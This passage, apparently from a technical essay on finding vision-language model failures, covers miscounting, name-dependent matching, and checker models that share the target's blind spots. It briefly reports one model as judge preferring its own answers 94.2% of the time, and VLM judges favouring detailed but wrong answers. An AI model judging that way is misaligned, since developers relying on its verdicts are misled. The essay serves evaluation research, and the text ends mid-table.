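Suppose a factory uses a VLM to check photographs of glazed tiles, and the model labels some flat tiles as warped. These tiles all have hairline cracks in the glaze that run side by side and lie closer together towards one edge. Narrowing spacing is a clue to slope, as with the polka dots, so the model may be mistaking the pattern for a surface that curves away. An engineer who has noticed a few of these tiles wants to find more with a search tool.

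The single word "crazing" is the easiest description to try, and it is correct, but it covers every crack pattern in every glaze. If one crazed tile in 50 has the narrowing pattern, 100 photographs of crazed tiles will contain two of them on average. Even if the model fails on both, the failure rate is 2%, so a tool that looks for groups with an error rate 10% above normal would discard the word.

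The engineer could write a sentence instead, such as "parallel hairline cracks that get closer together towards one edge". A person could use this description to sort photographs quite well. The tool would probably struggle, because it passes the sentence to CLIP or to an image generator. The captions these models learn from rarely describe how the spacing of lines changes, and the OpenCLIP models can barely tell left from right. Most of the results would probably be cracked tiles of any kind.

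A formula describes the pattern more exactly. Let x run from 0 at one edge of the tile to 1 at the other, and let the distance between neighbouring cracks be

d(x) = 3(1 − kx) millimetres.

With k = 0 the cracks are evenly spaced, and with k = 0.5 the gaps shrink from 3 mm to 1.5 mm. CLIP can't use k, but a drawing program could produce thousands of flat tiles that differ only in k, and the right answer would always be "flat". Another program could measure the crack spacing in the factory's existing photographs and pick out the tiles with a high k. As with simulated camera noise, though, someone must already suspect the cause, and the drawings must be realistic.

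Searching with a sample image requires no such insight, because the tool can embed a photograph of a misjudged tile and retrieve its nearest neighbours. Whether this works depends on the encoder. If the tile is 30 cm wide and the encoder shrinks the photograph to 224 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.3 mm. Cracks 1.5 mm apart then blur together, and the search may return tiles of the same colour instead. Cutting the photograph into 5 cm squares would make the cracks visible again, at 0.2 mm per pixel, but the gaps between them narrow by only about a quarter of a millimetre across each square, which would be hard to detect.

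The formula would find the most cases if the tool can draw or measure. The engineer would still have to begin with the sample images, because they are the only evidence available when someone first notices the misjudged tiles. Comparing them with tiles that the model judged correctly might suggest that spacing matters, and the drawing program could then test that idea. If the errors began at about k = 0.3, the engineer could say in plain English that the model reports flat tiles as warped when the cracks at one edge are less than about 70% as far apart as those at the other.

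## Counting and small spatial errors

Unlike the failure with the cracked tiles, miscounting already has a name. Although people rarely put exact numbers in captions, a language model prompted for the weaknesses of VLMs will probably output "miscounts objects" early on. But that description doesn't specify when the failure occurs. Recent models count correctly in many pictures, and a developer needs to know which ones they get wrong.

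### A name that fits too many pictures

Suppose a bakery uses a VLM to count the rolls on each tray, and the model miscounts 136 of 1,000 trays. It miscounts 16 of the 800 trays where the rolls lie apart, and 120 of the other 200, which each have more than 12 rolls, some of them touching.

| Description of the failure | Photographs that fit | Failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
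| Miscounts rolls | 1,000 | 136 | 13.6% | 100% |
| Miscounts more than 12 rolls when some touch | 200 | 120 | 60% | 88% |

The description "miscounts rolls" fits every photograph, because the bakery asks for a count each time, so it has perfect recall but doesn't help anyone choose which trays to check. With the longer description, a person could catch 120 of the 136 mistakes by checking 200 trays by hand.

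The short description also becomes less useful as models improve. If a model gets 70% of counts wrong, "miscounts objects" has a precision of 70%. If a better model fails only on crowded pictures, most of the pictures that fit the same phrase are ones the model counts correctly.

Two tasks that both go by the name "counting connected components" gave very different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, which shows how little a task's name can predict. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), the model had to count the separate black regions in small grid pictures with numbered rows and columns, and it was right in all 12 cases. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), it had to count the separate groups of joined dots in realistic scenes, and it was right in one case out of five. The samples are small, but a gap this wide would be very unlikely by chance.

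### Which pictures a model miscounts

In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how well eight VLMs count shapes in pictures without most of the usual difficulties. The pictures showed outlines of triangles, squares and circles on a white background, all the same size and none overlapping, with one to 20 of each shape present. Each model received 200 pictures with one kind of shape, 200 with two and 200 with all three. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the exact number for a shape 60% of the time with one kind, 56% with two and 45% with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 58% to 54% to 30%.

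Guo and colleagues conclude that models count reliably when a picture has one kind of shape and fail when it has several, but 60% accuracy on one kind isn't reliable. The pictures with more kinds of shape also contain more shapes in total, averaging about 10 for one kind, 21 for two and 32 for three, so the total may matter more than the mixture. A test with 21 shapes in every picture, of one, two or three kinds, would separate the effect of the mixture from that of the total.

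The wrong answers were usually close. With one kind of shape, Qwen2.5's answers were off by 4% on average, and a simple calculation shows how such small errors can add up to a 60% score. Suppose a model overlooks each shape with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It then gets n shapes exactly right with probability 0.95^n, which is 77% for five shapes and 36% for 20. The average over all the numbers from one to 20 is

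(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰) / 20 ≈ 0.61.

A model that missed a small, constant share of the shapes would therefore score roughly what Qwen2.5 did, without any special difficulty with large numbers. A constant rate wouldn't explain the results for three kinds of shape, where Gemini's average error rose from 4% to 13%. With 13% in place of 5%, the formula gives a score of 31%, close to Gemini's 30%, so the model seems to overlook a larger share of the shapes in these pictures. The calculation ignores shapes that a model counts twice, so it is only a rough guide.

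Overlap and colour also affect how well models count. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, drew one to eight irregular blobs, either apart or overlapping by 60% to 80%, and either all in one colour or each in its own. The models became less accurate as the number of blobs rose, and much less accurate when the blobs overlapped. Giving each overlapping blob its own colour helped them. People took longer on the overlapping blobs but lost only a little accuracy.

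When Guo and colleagues gave their shapes random colours, GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V counted better, but Qwen2.5 and Ernie 4.5 counted considerably worse. A rule that predicts one model's mistakes may therefore be wrong for another.

### How current models do

Most of the models in those experiments date from 2024 or 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones on ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks with five pictures each. Eight of the tasks involve counting, and others involve following a line or finding small differences between shapes. Three people solved 96.1% on average, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 pictures, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved three.

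On the counting tasks, every model's answers rose too slowly as the true number increased, so it missed a larger share of the objects in more crowded scenes. For example, a hypothetical model whose average answer for n objects was 2 + 0.6n would be right at five objects but miss six out of 20 and 14 out of 40.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested still newer models on 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. A model passes a question if at least one of its three answers is right. The table gives the percentage of questions passed for counting and some spatial skills.

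| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | Seed-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 27.5 | 22.9 | 26.0 |
| Relative orientation and change of viewpoint | 56.5 | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| Recognising contours | 68.9 | 54.1 | 49.2 |
| Recognising mirror images | 79.7 | 78.1 | 70.3 |
| Tracing lines | 84.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 |
| Recognising grids | 92.6 | 63.0 | 75.3 |

Counting was the weakest of the 21 skills for all three models, and it has improved less than some spatial skills. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 28% of the line-tracing questions and 10.7% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percentage points higher on line tracing and about 17 points higher on counting.

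Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well, so these figures don't mean that GPT-6 Astra miscounts three quarters of everyday pictures. One of the remaining questions asks how many rings in a picture have the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. The set also seems small, since the percentages are consistent with only 131 counting questions. The scores are good evidence that hard cases remain, but finding out what makes them hard would require sorting them by number of objects, spacing and overlap.

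### Serial looking and the limits of words

People can take in up to about four to six objects at a glance. Beyond that, they attend to the objects one after another, which takes longer. Budny and colleagues argue that VLMs can't examine a picture step by step in this way, even though they write text step by step. If that's right, models should fail on the pictures that take people longest.

In the counting experiment, models were less accurate where people were slower, with a correlation of −0.97 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But the reported significance level is consistent with a calculation from eight points, presumably one for each number of blobs. As the number of blobs rises, people slow down and models become less accurate, so almost anything that makes larger numbers harder to count would produce a similar correlation, including a constant chance of overlooking each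 blob.

Another of their tasks provides better evidence. The task is to pick, from six figures, the one that breaks a geometric rule the other five follow, such as having parallel lines. Across 37 rules, four VLMs tended to be less accurate on the rules that took people longer (correlation −0.73). People also tended to be less accurate on the rules where the models were less accurate (correlation 0.75), so reaction time may partly reflect how difficult a rule is for anyone.

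Reaction times could help a search even if the explanation is wrong. An engineer could time people on a sample of a company's photographs and test the target most heavily on the ones that took them longest. Nobody would have to describe the photographs first, so this might find failures that a proposer wouldn't think of.

BabyVision gives the main rival explanation, that models lose whatever they can't put into words. The two explanations overlap, because Budny and colleagues also think that models depend on text for their step-by-step work. They therefore predicted that separate colours would help, since a model can list "the red one" and "the blue one" as it counts. The colours did help, but they also make it easier to see where one blob ends and the next begins, which would help an image encoder even if the model never named the blobs.

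A fairly simple experiment could separate these effects. One set of pictures would show overlapping blobs in several clearly different greens, and a second set would use colours that are just as far apart visually but have different common names. If names matter, the blobs in the second set should be easier for models to count.

Zhang and colleagues designed ActiveVision around a similar idea. Its pictures are meant to contain more detail than a single description can hold, so that a model has to keep going back to the image. The researchers point out that 20 scattered dots have 190 pairwise relations. But all 190 follow from the dots' coordinates, which take only 120 digits at three digits per number. Text can easily hold that many digits, so the difficulty is in writing the right coordinates.

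For the picture with 106 rings, the models referred to coordinates in their written reasoning, which Su and colleagues call "pseudo-measurement". GPT-6 Astra's three totals were 56, 78 and 121. This single example shows that a detailed written count can be far from accurate, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers.

More reasoning in words helped only a little on ActiveVision. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased the number of pictures it solved from two to nine, and made each answer almost a hundred times as expensive. Both explanations predict a small gain, so the result doesn't favour either.

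Letting the models crop the image and write and run code helped more. Fable 5 then solved 43 of the 85 pictures, GPT-5.5 solved 32 and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 21. The remaining failures suggest that the models still have trouble checking what they see. In one case, a program for finding the corridors of a maze classified a shadowed hedge as an opening, and the model accepted the resulting path even though it had a picture showing the mistake.

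Models can also learn where to look. In *Learning to Look Beyond Screens*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to find buttons and other targets in screenshots by cropping and enlarging parts of them. The reinforcement learning reward depended partly on whether the crops covered the target. On PerceptionBench, which tests ten visual abilities without using screenshots, this training raised the overall score by about three points for one model and seven for the other, compared with models that had only learned to imitate examples of cropping. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the PerceptionBench score fell.

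The image encoder and connector stayed fixed throughout this training, so the gains came from changes in the language model, which learned to choose better views. This fits the serial account fairly well, but a crop also gives the encoder an enlarged image, so poor resolution could have caused some of the original errors.

### Errors after a correct reading

Sometimes a model reads a picture correctly and still gives the wrong number. Liu tested this with drawings of numbered dots joined by lines in a grid. The model answers two counting questions about each drawing. One is harder in theory than the other, and Liu calls the pair complexity twins. One question might ask how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one without visiting a dot twice. The other might ask for the number of spanning trees, which are sets of lines that connect all the dots without forming a loop.

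In theory, counting routes is harder than counting spanning trees as drawings grow. But one drawing of four by five dots has only 200 routes, compared with 324,268 spanning trees. Liu could therefore check whether the type of problem or the size of the answer matters more.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a low reasoning setting, had to list the lines in the drawing before it answered. It gave 144 wrong answers, and in 115 of them (80%) it had listed the lines exactly right. It also failed the other 29 questions when given the correct information as text, so misreading may not have been the main obstacle there either. Reporting the failure as "fails to see the lines in diagrams" would therefore give the wrong cause for most of these errors.

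The size of the answer predicted the errors much better than the type of problem did. Each time the correct answer grew tenfold, the odds of getting it exactly right fell by a factor of 2.38. For example, if the model were right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) for answers around 100, its odds for answers around 10,000 would be 4 / 2.38² ≈ 0.71, or a 41% chance of being right. The description "miscounts" leaves out this sort of rule, which depends on a quantity that nobody can see in the picture without working out the answer.

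The remedy depends on the cause. Better image processing wouldn't help much with a model that already reads the drawing correctly. Asking for a program instead of an answer raised the score on the same 392 questions from 63% to 93%.

On larger drawings, from seven by seven to ten by ten dots, the main cause of errors became the model's misreading of the drawing. Programs written from a correct list of lines solved 57 of 60 questions, but programs written from the picture alone solved six. In a new set of 96 drawings, the model missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. A ten-by-ten drawing has about 150 lines, so at these rates the model would miss nearly three, and missing even one can make the count wrong.

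When Liu rotated drawings by 90 degrees, the model missed more of the lines that had become horizontal. "Misses horizontal lines in large grids" is a short and fairly precise description of this failure, but a language model would be unlikely to propose it. Liu found the pattern by comparing the model's transcriptions with the drawings line by line. When each drawing was read once upright and once rotated, and any disagreements were checked in close-up, 86 of the 96 transcriptions were exact. Reading the upright drawing twice, with the same checks, gave 57 exact transcriptions.

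These results come mainly from Google's own models, and weaker models often misread even the small drawings. Gemma 4 31B, without a reasoning step, got the transcription wrong in more than 40% of the line-drawing questions. The questions also differ from ordinary counting, such as counting the rolls on a tray. Most mistakes in that task probably come from finding the rolls, since a model that has found them all only has to add them up.

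The printed numbers may also have helped. Each line between numbered dots can be identified by its endpoints, such as "from 3 to 4", while the 106 rings have no labels. Removing the numbers from Liu's dots, or printing numbers on the rings, would show how much a model relies on labels to count.

### Why attribute lists miss relations

Tools such as HiBug2 describe pictures with lists of attributes and look for combinations with high error rates, but these attributes don't capture how objects relate, such as whether two rolls touch or one object hides another. Suppose a detector misses bicycles when a person stands in front of them. The attributes "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" fit these pictures, but they also fit a picture of a bicycle hiding someone's legs, because the list doesn't record which object is in front.

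A developer could add "hidden by a person" as a single attribute. But covering five relations between 80 kinds of object would require 80 × 79 × 5 = 31,600 such attributes, even without relations between two objects of the same kind.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole sentences instead, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Some sentences come from a language model's general knowledge and others from descriptions of image regions. A VLM then scores how well each object fits a sentence, from 0 to 1, based on the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". The tool keeps a sentence if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It accepted dumpsters that look like trucks as a real failure and rejected very distant cars because the errors didn't follow a consistent trend.

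To test the tool, three computer vision researchers reviewed the errors of several models and defined 21 kinds of detection failure. The tool's 102 sentences covered 90% of these, and 74% of the sentences were relevant. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes, which covered 71% of the failures, and 36% of the combinations were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both coverage and relevance. It had also written sentences for the new tool, so its judgements may be biased towards its own wording. The new tool's advantage was smaller on a measure based on human annotation. Of the ten objects that each tool ranked highest for a failure, 73% were examples of that failure with the new tool and 63% with HiBug2.

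So relational failures can usually be put into words, but a list of attributes loses them because it leaves out the grammar. Like SpotCheck, though, the test leaves out failures that nobody could describe, because Zhang and colleagues replaced any model error outside the three researchers' categories with the correct answer.

### Making pictures with an exact count

When a pipeline makes its test images from text, the image generator may also get counts and positions wrong. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on prompts that seem easy to people, such as a request for a dog with five legs. Gemini-3-Pro-Image followed 54.8% of the prompts correctly and GPT-Image-2 followed 51.2%. Generators probably do better on ordinary requests, since students chose these prompts because leading models failed on them in late 2025. The prompts also cover more than counts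 and positions. Still, a search for counting failures needs unusual and exact images, which are hard to generate.

Suppose a tool prompts an image generator for 100 pictures of nine cups, and only half of them show nine. The vision model being tested counts correctly 90% of the time, whatever the number. If the tool scores every answer against nine, it records five real miscounts in the 50 correct pictures. In the other 50, it marks the model wrong 45 times for correctly reporting a different number. Most of the recorded failures would be the generator's mistakes.

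ActiveVision avoids much of this by having a program place the objects, which fixes the correct answer. GPT-Image-2 then changes only the appearance, for example by turning plain curves into ropes. The generator could still add or remove something, but people's answers matched the program's 96.1% of the time, so this can't have happened often. As with the drawn tiles, a program can also vary one property at a time, such as the number of objects or their spacing.

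## When the checking model has the same blind spot

Even with an exact picture, a search depends on its checker, which is often another VLM. Developers train most VLMs in similar ways on similar data. If the checker and the model being tested fail on the same pictures, for example because both depend on having a name for what they compare, the checker will tend to accept answers it should reject.

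### Matching things with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a matching task. The model receives two images, the first with a point labelled "REF" and the second with four points labelled A to D. It has to pick which of the four matches REF, so guessing is right 25% of the time.

One version uses photographs of two objects of the same kind, such as two bicycles. Some of the marked parts have common names, such as the pedal, while others don't, such as the joint between the head tube and the top tube. Shahgir and colleagues sorted the parts by hand, which gave about 11,400 questions on named parts and 11,800 on unnamed ones.

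A second version uses drawings. Ten are common shapes such as a square, a circle and a star. The others are "squiggles", which a program draws by running a smooth curve through random points.

The third version uses faces of celebrities and of people an AI system invented. An image generator made four new pictures of each person from one example. All the faces are of East Asian men, so that a model can't use gender or ethnicity as a shortcut. Each model's celebrity set contains only people that model could name.

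Shahgir and colleagues measured performance in three ways. For the direct answer, the model gives a letter immediately. For the step-by-step answer, it writes out its reasoning first. The probe compares the model's internal representations of the marked spots and picks the option most similar to "REF". The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

| What the model matches | Direct | Step by step | Probe |
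|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed parts | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Faces the model can name | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The effect was largest for the squiggles, where reasoning in words lowered the score from 57.1% to 37.7%, although the probe could pick the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. In one example, a smaller Qwen model described the reference squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, gave one of the options the same description, and wrongly chose that option. In another example, it located two of the four points on a car at the top of the rear window and chose the one that was actually at the bottom.

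The faces are weaker evidence because the direct score and the probe's score fall by similar amounts from known to unknown faces, 18 and 19 points, so the model's internal representations also distinguish unknown faces less well. The image generator may also have drawn the celebrities more consistently because its training data included them.

Squiggles have a similar problem, since two tangles look more alike than a square and a star do. Results from another model, InternVL3.5-14B, help rule out this similarity as the explanation. The probe did about equally well on common shapes (89.5%) and squiggles (90.4%), but the better of the two verbal scores was 90.9% for common shapes and 32.6% for squiggles. The model's internal representations separated both kinds of shape, but it could use this information in its answers only for shapes with names.

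Gemma 3 4B is an exception to the pattern on two tasks. It scored close to chance on object parts, whether or not they had names, and it matched paintings by style no better when it could name the painter. All the models tested are fairly small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Among the Qwen models, the direct score on squiggles rose with size from 29.0% to 48.4% to 57.1%, so a much larger model may depend less on names.

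### Words inside the model

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the models do with a shape. A language model normally converts its internal state into a word only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to the states at earlier layers and shows which word each state is closest to.

For a picture of a star, the lens on Gemma 3 12B gave unrelated words such as "and" up to about layer 30. It then gave "triangle" and "pointed", and by about layer 34 it gave "star", followed by "five". For a squiggle, it gave "legs".

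They also measured how much these words differ between the shapes in a picture. If A and B are the sets of words that the lens gives for two shapes, the Jaccard distance between them is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a star gives "star", "five" and "pointed", while an arrow gives "arrow", "line" and "pointed". The sets share one word out of five, so the distance is 0.8. Two squiggles that give "legs", "line", "black" and "legs", "line", "curve" share two words out of four, so their distance is 0.5. In both models Shahgir and colleagues plotted, known shapes and faces had larger distances than unknown ones from layer 4 onwards.

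### Teaching names and teaching comparison

The lens shows that words are correlated with good performance, but not that they improve it. To test whether they do, Shahgir and colleagues taught two models made-up names for the squiggles. The training used single images with at most two shapes and questions such as "What is this shape called?", so the models never practised matching across two images.

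Before training, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29.0% of the squiggles. After training, it matched 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2" as names, 70.2% with human names such as "Mary", and 86.0% with names of ordinary objects such as "brick". Gemma 3 4B rose from 30.5% to 65.1% with random strings, 41.0% with human names, and 50.5% with object names. In its written reasoning, the trained Qwen model described both the reference squiggle and option D as a stack of bricks, and chose D.

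This is better evidence than comparing squiggles with squares, because the shapes stay the same and only the training differs. But the probe's score also rose after training, so the models had learned both to name the squiggles and to represent them more distinctly. Training on the same pictures without names, for instance by asking about their colour, would show how much the names contribute.

Training on the matching task itself worked even better. After 1,000 pairs of squiggle images, Qwen3-VL-2B matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.4% of small mazes, which it hadn't trained on. Its scores fell to about 61% for the most complex squiggles and 63% for the largest mazes. Its Jaccard distances were smaller than those of the model that had learned object names, so it seems to have compared the shapes without labelling them.

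Shahgir and colleagues conclude that models learn to depend on names as a shortcut during training, and that the architecture doesn't require it. The evidence is good for drawn shapes but weaker for photographs. Squiggle training raised Qwen3-VL-2B's score on named object parts from 36.6% to 52.3%, but on unnamed parts only from 32.4% to 38.1%. If the training had simply removed the need for names, the score on unnamed parts should have risen at least as much.

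### How a nameless difference drops out of a search

Suppose a locksmith uses a VLM to match a photograph of a customer's key to the right blank. The VLM confuses two blanks whose grooves have slightly different outlines. The locksmith's supplier tests the VLM with a pipeline in which the captioner, the question writer and the checker are all VLMs with the same blind spot.

The captioner writes "a brass key with a round head" for both blanks. A tool that compares captions finds no difference between them.

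The question writer works from the captions and asks about the colour of the metal or the shape of the head, which the target answers correctly. The question writer could still ask about the groove, because "Which blank matches this key?" needs no special word, just as the squiggle test needed no word for a squiggle. This is therefore the easiest stage for a difference without a name to pass through, as long as the question writer doesn't rely only on captions.

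If the question does come up, the target picks blank B when the right one is C. The checker receives the photographs and the answer, and describes both the key and blank B as having "a narrow groove with a step". It therefore accepts the answer, and the report lists no problem with grooves. Asking the checker to reason at length might make matters worse, as it did with the squiggles. A question writer trained on such verdicts would ask this question less often.

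Checkers miss many errors even when the errors are easy to describe. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) took good answers about images, inserted errors such as a wrong colour or position, and had four leading VLMs score them. They did the same with generated images. When the checkers scored one answer at a time, they failed to lower the score for 25% to 48% of the errors, depending on the model and the instructions. For generated images, the range was 32% to 56%.

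The checkers did better when they received the good and bad versions side by side, missing 12% to 23% of errors in answers and 18% to 36% in images. But a search rarely has the good version. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it usually made the side-by-side comparisons worse. Because another model proposed each error in words before people reviewed it, these figures are weak evidence about differences that have no description.

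Some checkers hardly use the picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs acting as judges often prefer the more informative answer, even when they can recognise that it contradicts the image. A detailed wrong description of a groove might therefore pass more easily than a vague one.

### Shared misses and independent ones

A developer might add a second checker. How much this helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. If each misses 40 of the same 100 errors, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

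| How the misses are related | Both miss | Only one misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 48 | 36 |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 28 | 24 | 48 |
| Completely shared | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If one checker misses 40 of 100 errors, adding a second with the same miss rate reduces the undetected errors to 16 when their misses are independent, and five such checkers would jointly miss about one. If the checkers all miss the same errors, 40 remain undetected however many are added. In general, if two checkers each miss a share p of the errors and their misses have a correlation of ρ, they jointly miss a share p² + ρp(1 − p).

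The same reasoning applies to a target and a single checker. Suppose each misreads a share p = 10% of all pictures, and their errors have correlation ρ. The checker then misreads a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the pictures that the target misreads. This share is 10% if the errors are independent and 55% if ρ = 0.5. In the second case, an engineer who tested the checker on a random sample of pictures would find it about 90% accurate, although it would misread more than half of the pictures that matter for the search.

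A checking model misses a failure only when it gives the same wrong answer as the target. If a picture shows nine rolls, and the target counts seven and the checker eight, the checker still marks the target wrong, even though it also misread the picture. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so the checker misses the failure.

### Whether model families share errors

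*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on about 20,000 everyday questions about photographs. The question-by-question correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Choosing a checker from a different developer therefore helps, but the checker would still share many of the target's errors. If both models had an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.53, the checker would misread 58% of the pictures that the target misreads.

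A standard formula gives the number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.53, ten models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than two. Using a different method, Bugaud estimates that his 17 models are equivalent to 2.9 independent ones.

These correlations don't prove that models share a blind spot, because some photographs are blurred and some questions are ambiguous, and those are hard for any model. Bugaud's results also contain evidence against a shared blind spot, since only 1.1% of the questions were missed by all 17 models. The best single model failed on about 8%, so for most of its errors at least one other model had the right answer.

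When the models disagree, it is hard to know which one is right. All 17 were right on only 41.6% of the questions, so an engineer who reviewed every question that at least one model got wrong would have to review more than half of the test. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority answer was wrong.

The models also tend to be insensitive to the same visual evidence. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Blurring tended to have little effect on the same questions across six VLMs, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between pairs of models, or 0.37 between models from different families.

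Zhang then took 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had barely reacted to the blur. Probes on the six models' image encoders distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models' most likely next word changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. The encoders' features contained information about the blur, much as the features in the slant experiment contained the angle.

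But a model can ignore a blur and still answer correctly. On one test, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the questions wrong where it reacted least to the blur and none where it reacted most. On another test the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% and 25%. Even when a probe detects blur, the encoder may have lost the detail needed to answer the question.

In fine comparisons, leading models seem to share a more specific tendency to miss real differences rather than report false ones. ActiveVision, the test by Zhang and colleagues, includes two tasks that require a model to name the panels that differ between two pictures. Over 18 runs, five models missed 73% to 100% of the real differences and wrongly flagged at most 21% of the identical panels. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every difference and raised no false alarms. A checker with this tendency would label the locksmith's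 key and the wrong blank as the same.

Across all 85 pictures in ActiveVision, the six models gave only 30 correct answers in total, so all six failed on at least 55 pictures. With the same scores and fully independent errors, all six would have failed on about 59. The models mostly succeeded on different pictures, which seems to count against shared errors. But when every model fails on nearly everything, adding more checkers achieves little, whether or not their errors are related.

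Research on text alone covers far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different developers. If that also holds for vision, improving the target and the checker together would leave fewer errors, but the checker might miss a larger share of them.

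Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of only 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges. At that correlation, the formula above gives about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their own estimate. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even smaller number.

In the extreme case, the checker and the target are the same model. In *VIABLE* (2026), a test of VLMs as judges of assistance for visually impaired people, GPT-5.4 preferred its own response to the reference response 94.2% of the time. Some of that may be a preference for its own style, but a checker that prefers the target's answer for any reason is of little use.

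No experiment here measures how often a target and a checker from different families share errors about nameless details. Shahgir and colleagues come closest. They found that Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models all did much worse on squiggles than on common shapes, but they report averages and don't say whether the models failed on the same squiggles.

### Checkers with different weaknesses

One remedy is a checker that doesn't answer in words. The probe on Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, matched 86.1% of squiggles by similarity alone. For the locksmith, a program could line up the outlines of two grooves and measure the gap between them. Both methods need to be given the locations to compare, and Shahgir and colleagues gave their probe the position of every marked spot. The probe was right only 61.6% of the time on unnamed object parts, so it would be unreliable there. A checker that uses the same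 image encoder as the target also lacks any detail that the encoder dropped.

A different type of checker won't necessarily make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types of automated judge on text and found that their errors were correlated. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training and disagreement among the human raters, which would affect any judge. A program that measures grooves is subject to neither cause, but it can only measure grooves.

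Another option is to look for signs of failure in the target's internal representations. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four VLMs. Before a model had answered, the probes could predict from its representation of the image whether it recognised the thing pictured. They were much less able to predict whether a model that recognised something would recall a fact about it.

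This approach needs access to the model's internals and labelled examples for the probes. To get the labels, Vo and colleagues asked each model questions such as "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" with the right name and with three wrong ones. Nobody can label examples this way when the detail has no name or the failure is still undiscovered.

Zhang's blurring method doesn't need such labels, but it gives a weak warning. On most perception tests, the chance that a wrong answer looked more suspicious than a right one was between 0.45 and 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It reached 0.87 for one model on science questions, though from a sample of only 46.

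The third remedy is to have a program make the pictures, as in ActiveVision, so that the search needs no checker. The program that draws the squiggles records which two are the same without describing either of them, which is how Shahgir and colleagues could find a failure on shapes that nobody can name. This remedy has limited coverage, because although a program can draw thousands of grooves, it can't mark the target's answers about photographs from the shop unless someone has recorded which blank each key fits.

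If the dependence on names is a learned shortcut, developers could also train it out of the checker without changing the target. Squiggle training made Qwen3-VL-2B somewhat better at describing small changes between two scenes in its own words. Another language model scored the descriptions, and the share that received at least 8 out of 10 rose from 24.7% to 33.1%. The improvement on unnamed object parts was small, which suggests that the training pictures would have to resemble the ones the checker will judge.

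Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which errors judges share, and drawn pictures could serve as that set. The supplier could give the target 200 drawn keys and pass its answers to the checker. If the target got 80 wrong and the checker accepted 56 of those, the checker would miss 70% of the target's errors on grooves. A report of no problem with grooves would then be weak evidence that none exists, however accurate the checker was on other pictures.

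## Reporting a failure that has no ready description

Even when the checker catches every mistake, someone still has to tell the developer what the search found. Suppose a bank uses a VLM to decide whether two signatures come from the same person, and a search finds 60 pairs of signatures by different people that the model wrongly accepts as matching. The bank's engineers suspect that the pairs share something in how the strokes bend, but no common phrase describes it.

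They could report the failure by handing over the 60 pairs, writing a program that draws more pairs like them, or coining a word, say "dreft", for whatever the pairs share. They could also give a direction or a region in an embedding space, which software can apply as a rule to any new pair.

| Form of report | Can a person understand it? | Does it predict new cases? | Can it guide a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
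| Set of examples | People can see each case but may disagree about what the cases share | Only through someone's judgement or a measure of similarity | Yes, as training data, if there are enough |
| Program that draws cases | Yes, if it has a few meaningful settings | Yes for drawings, but real images need a second program that measures them | Yes, because it can produce any amount of labelled training data |
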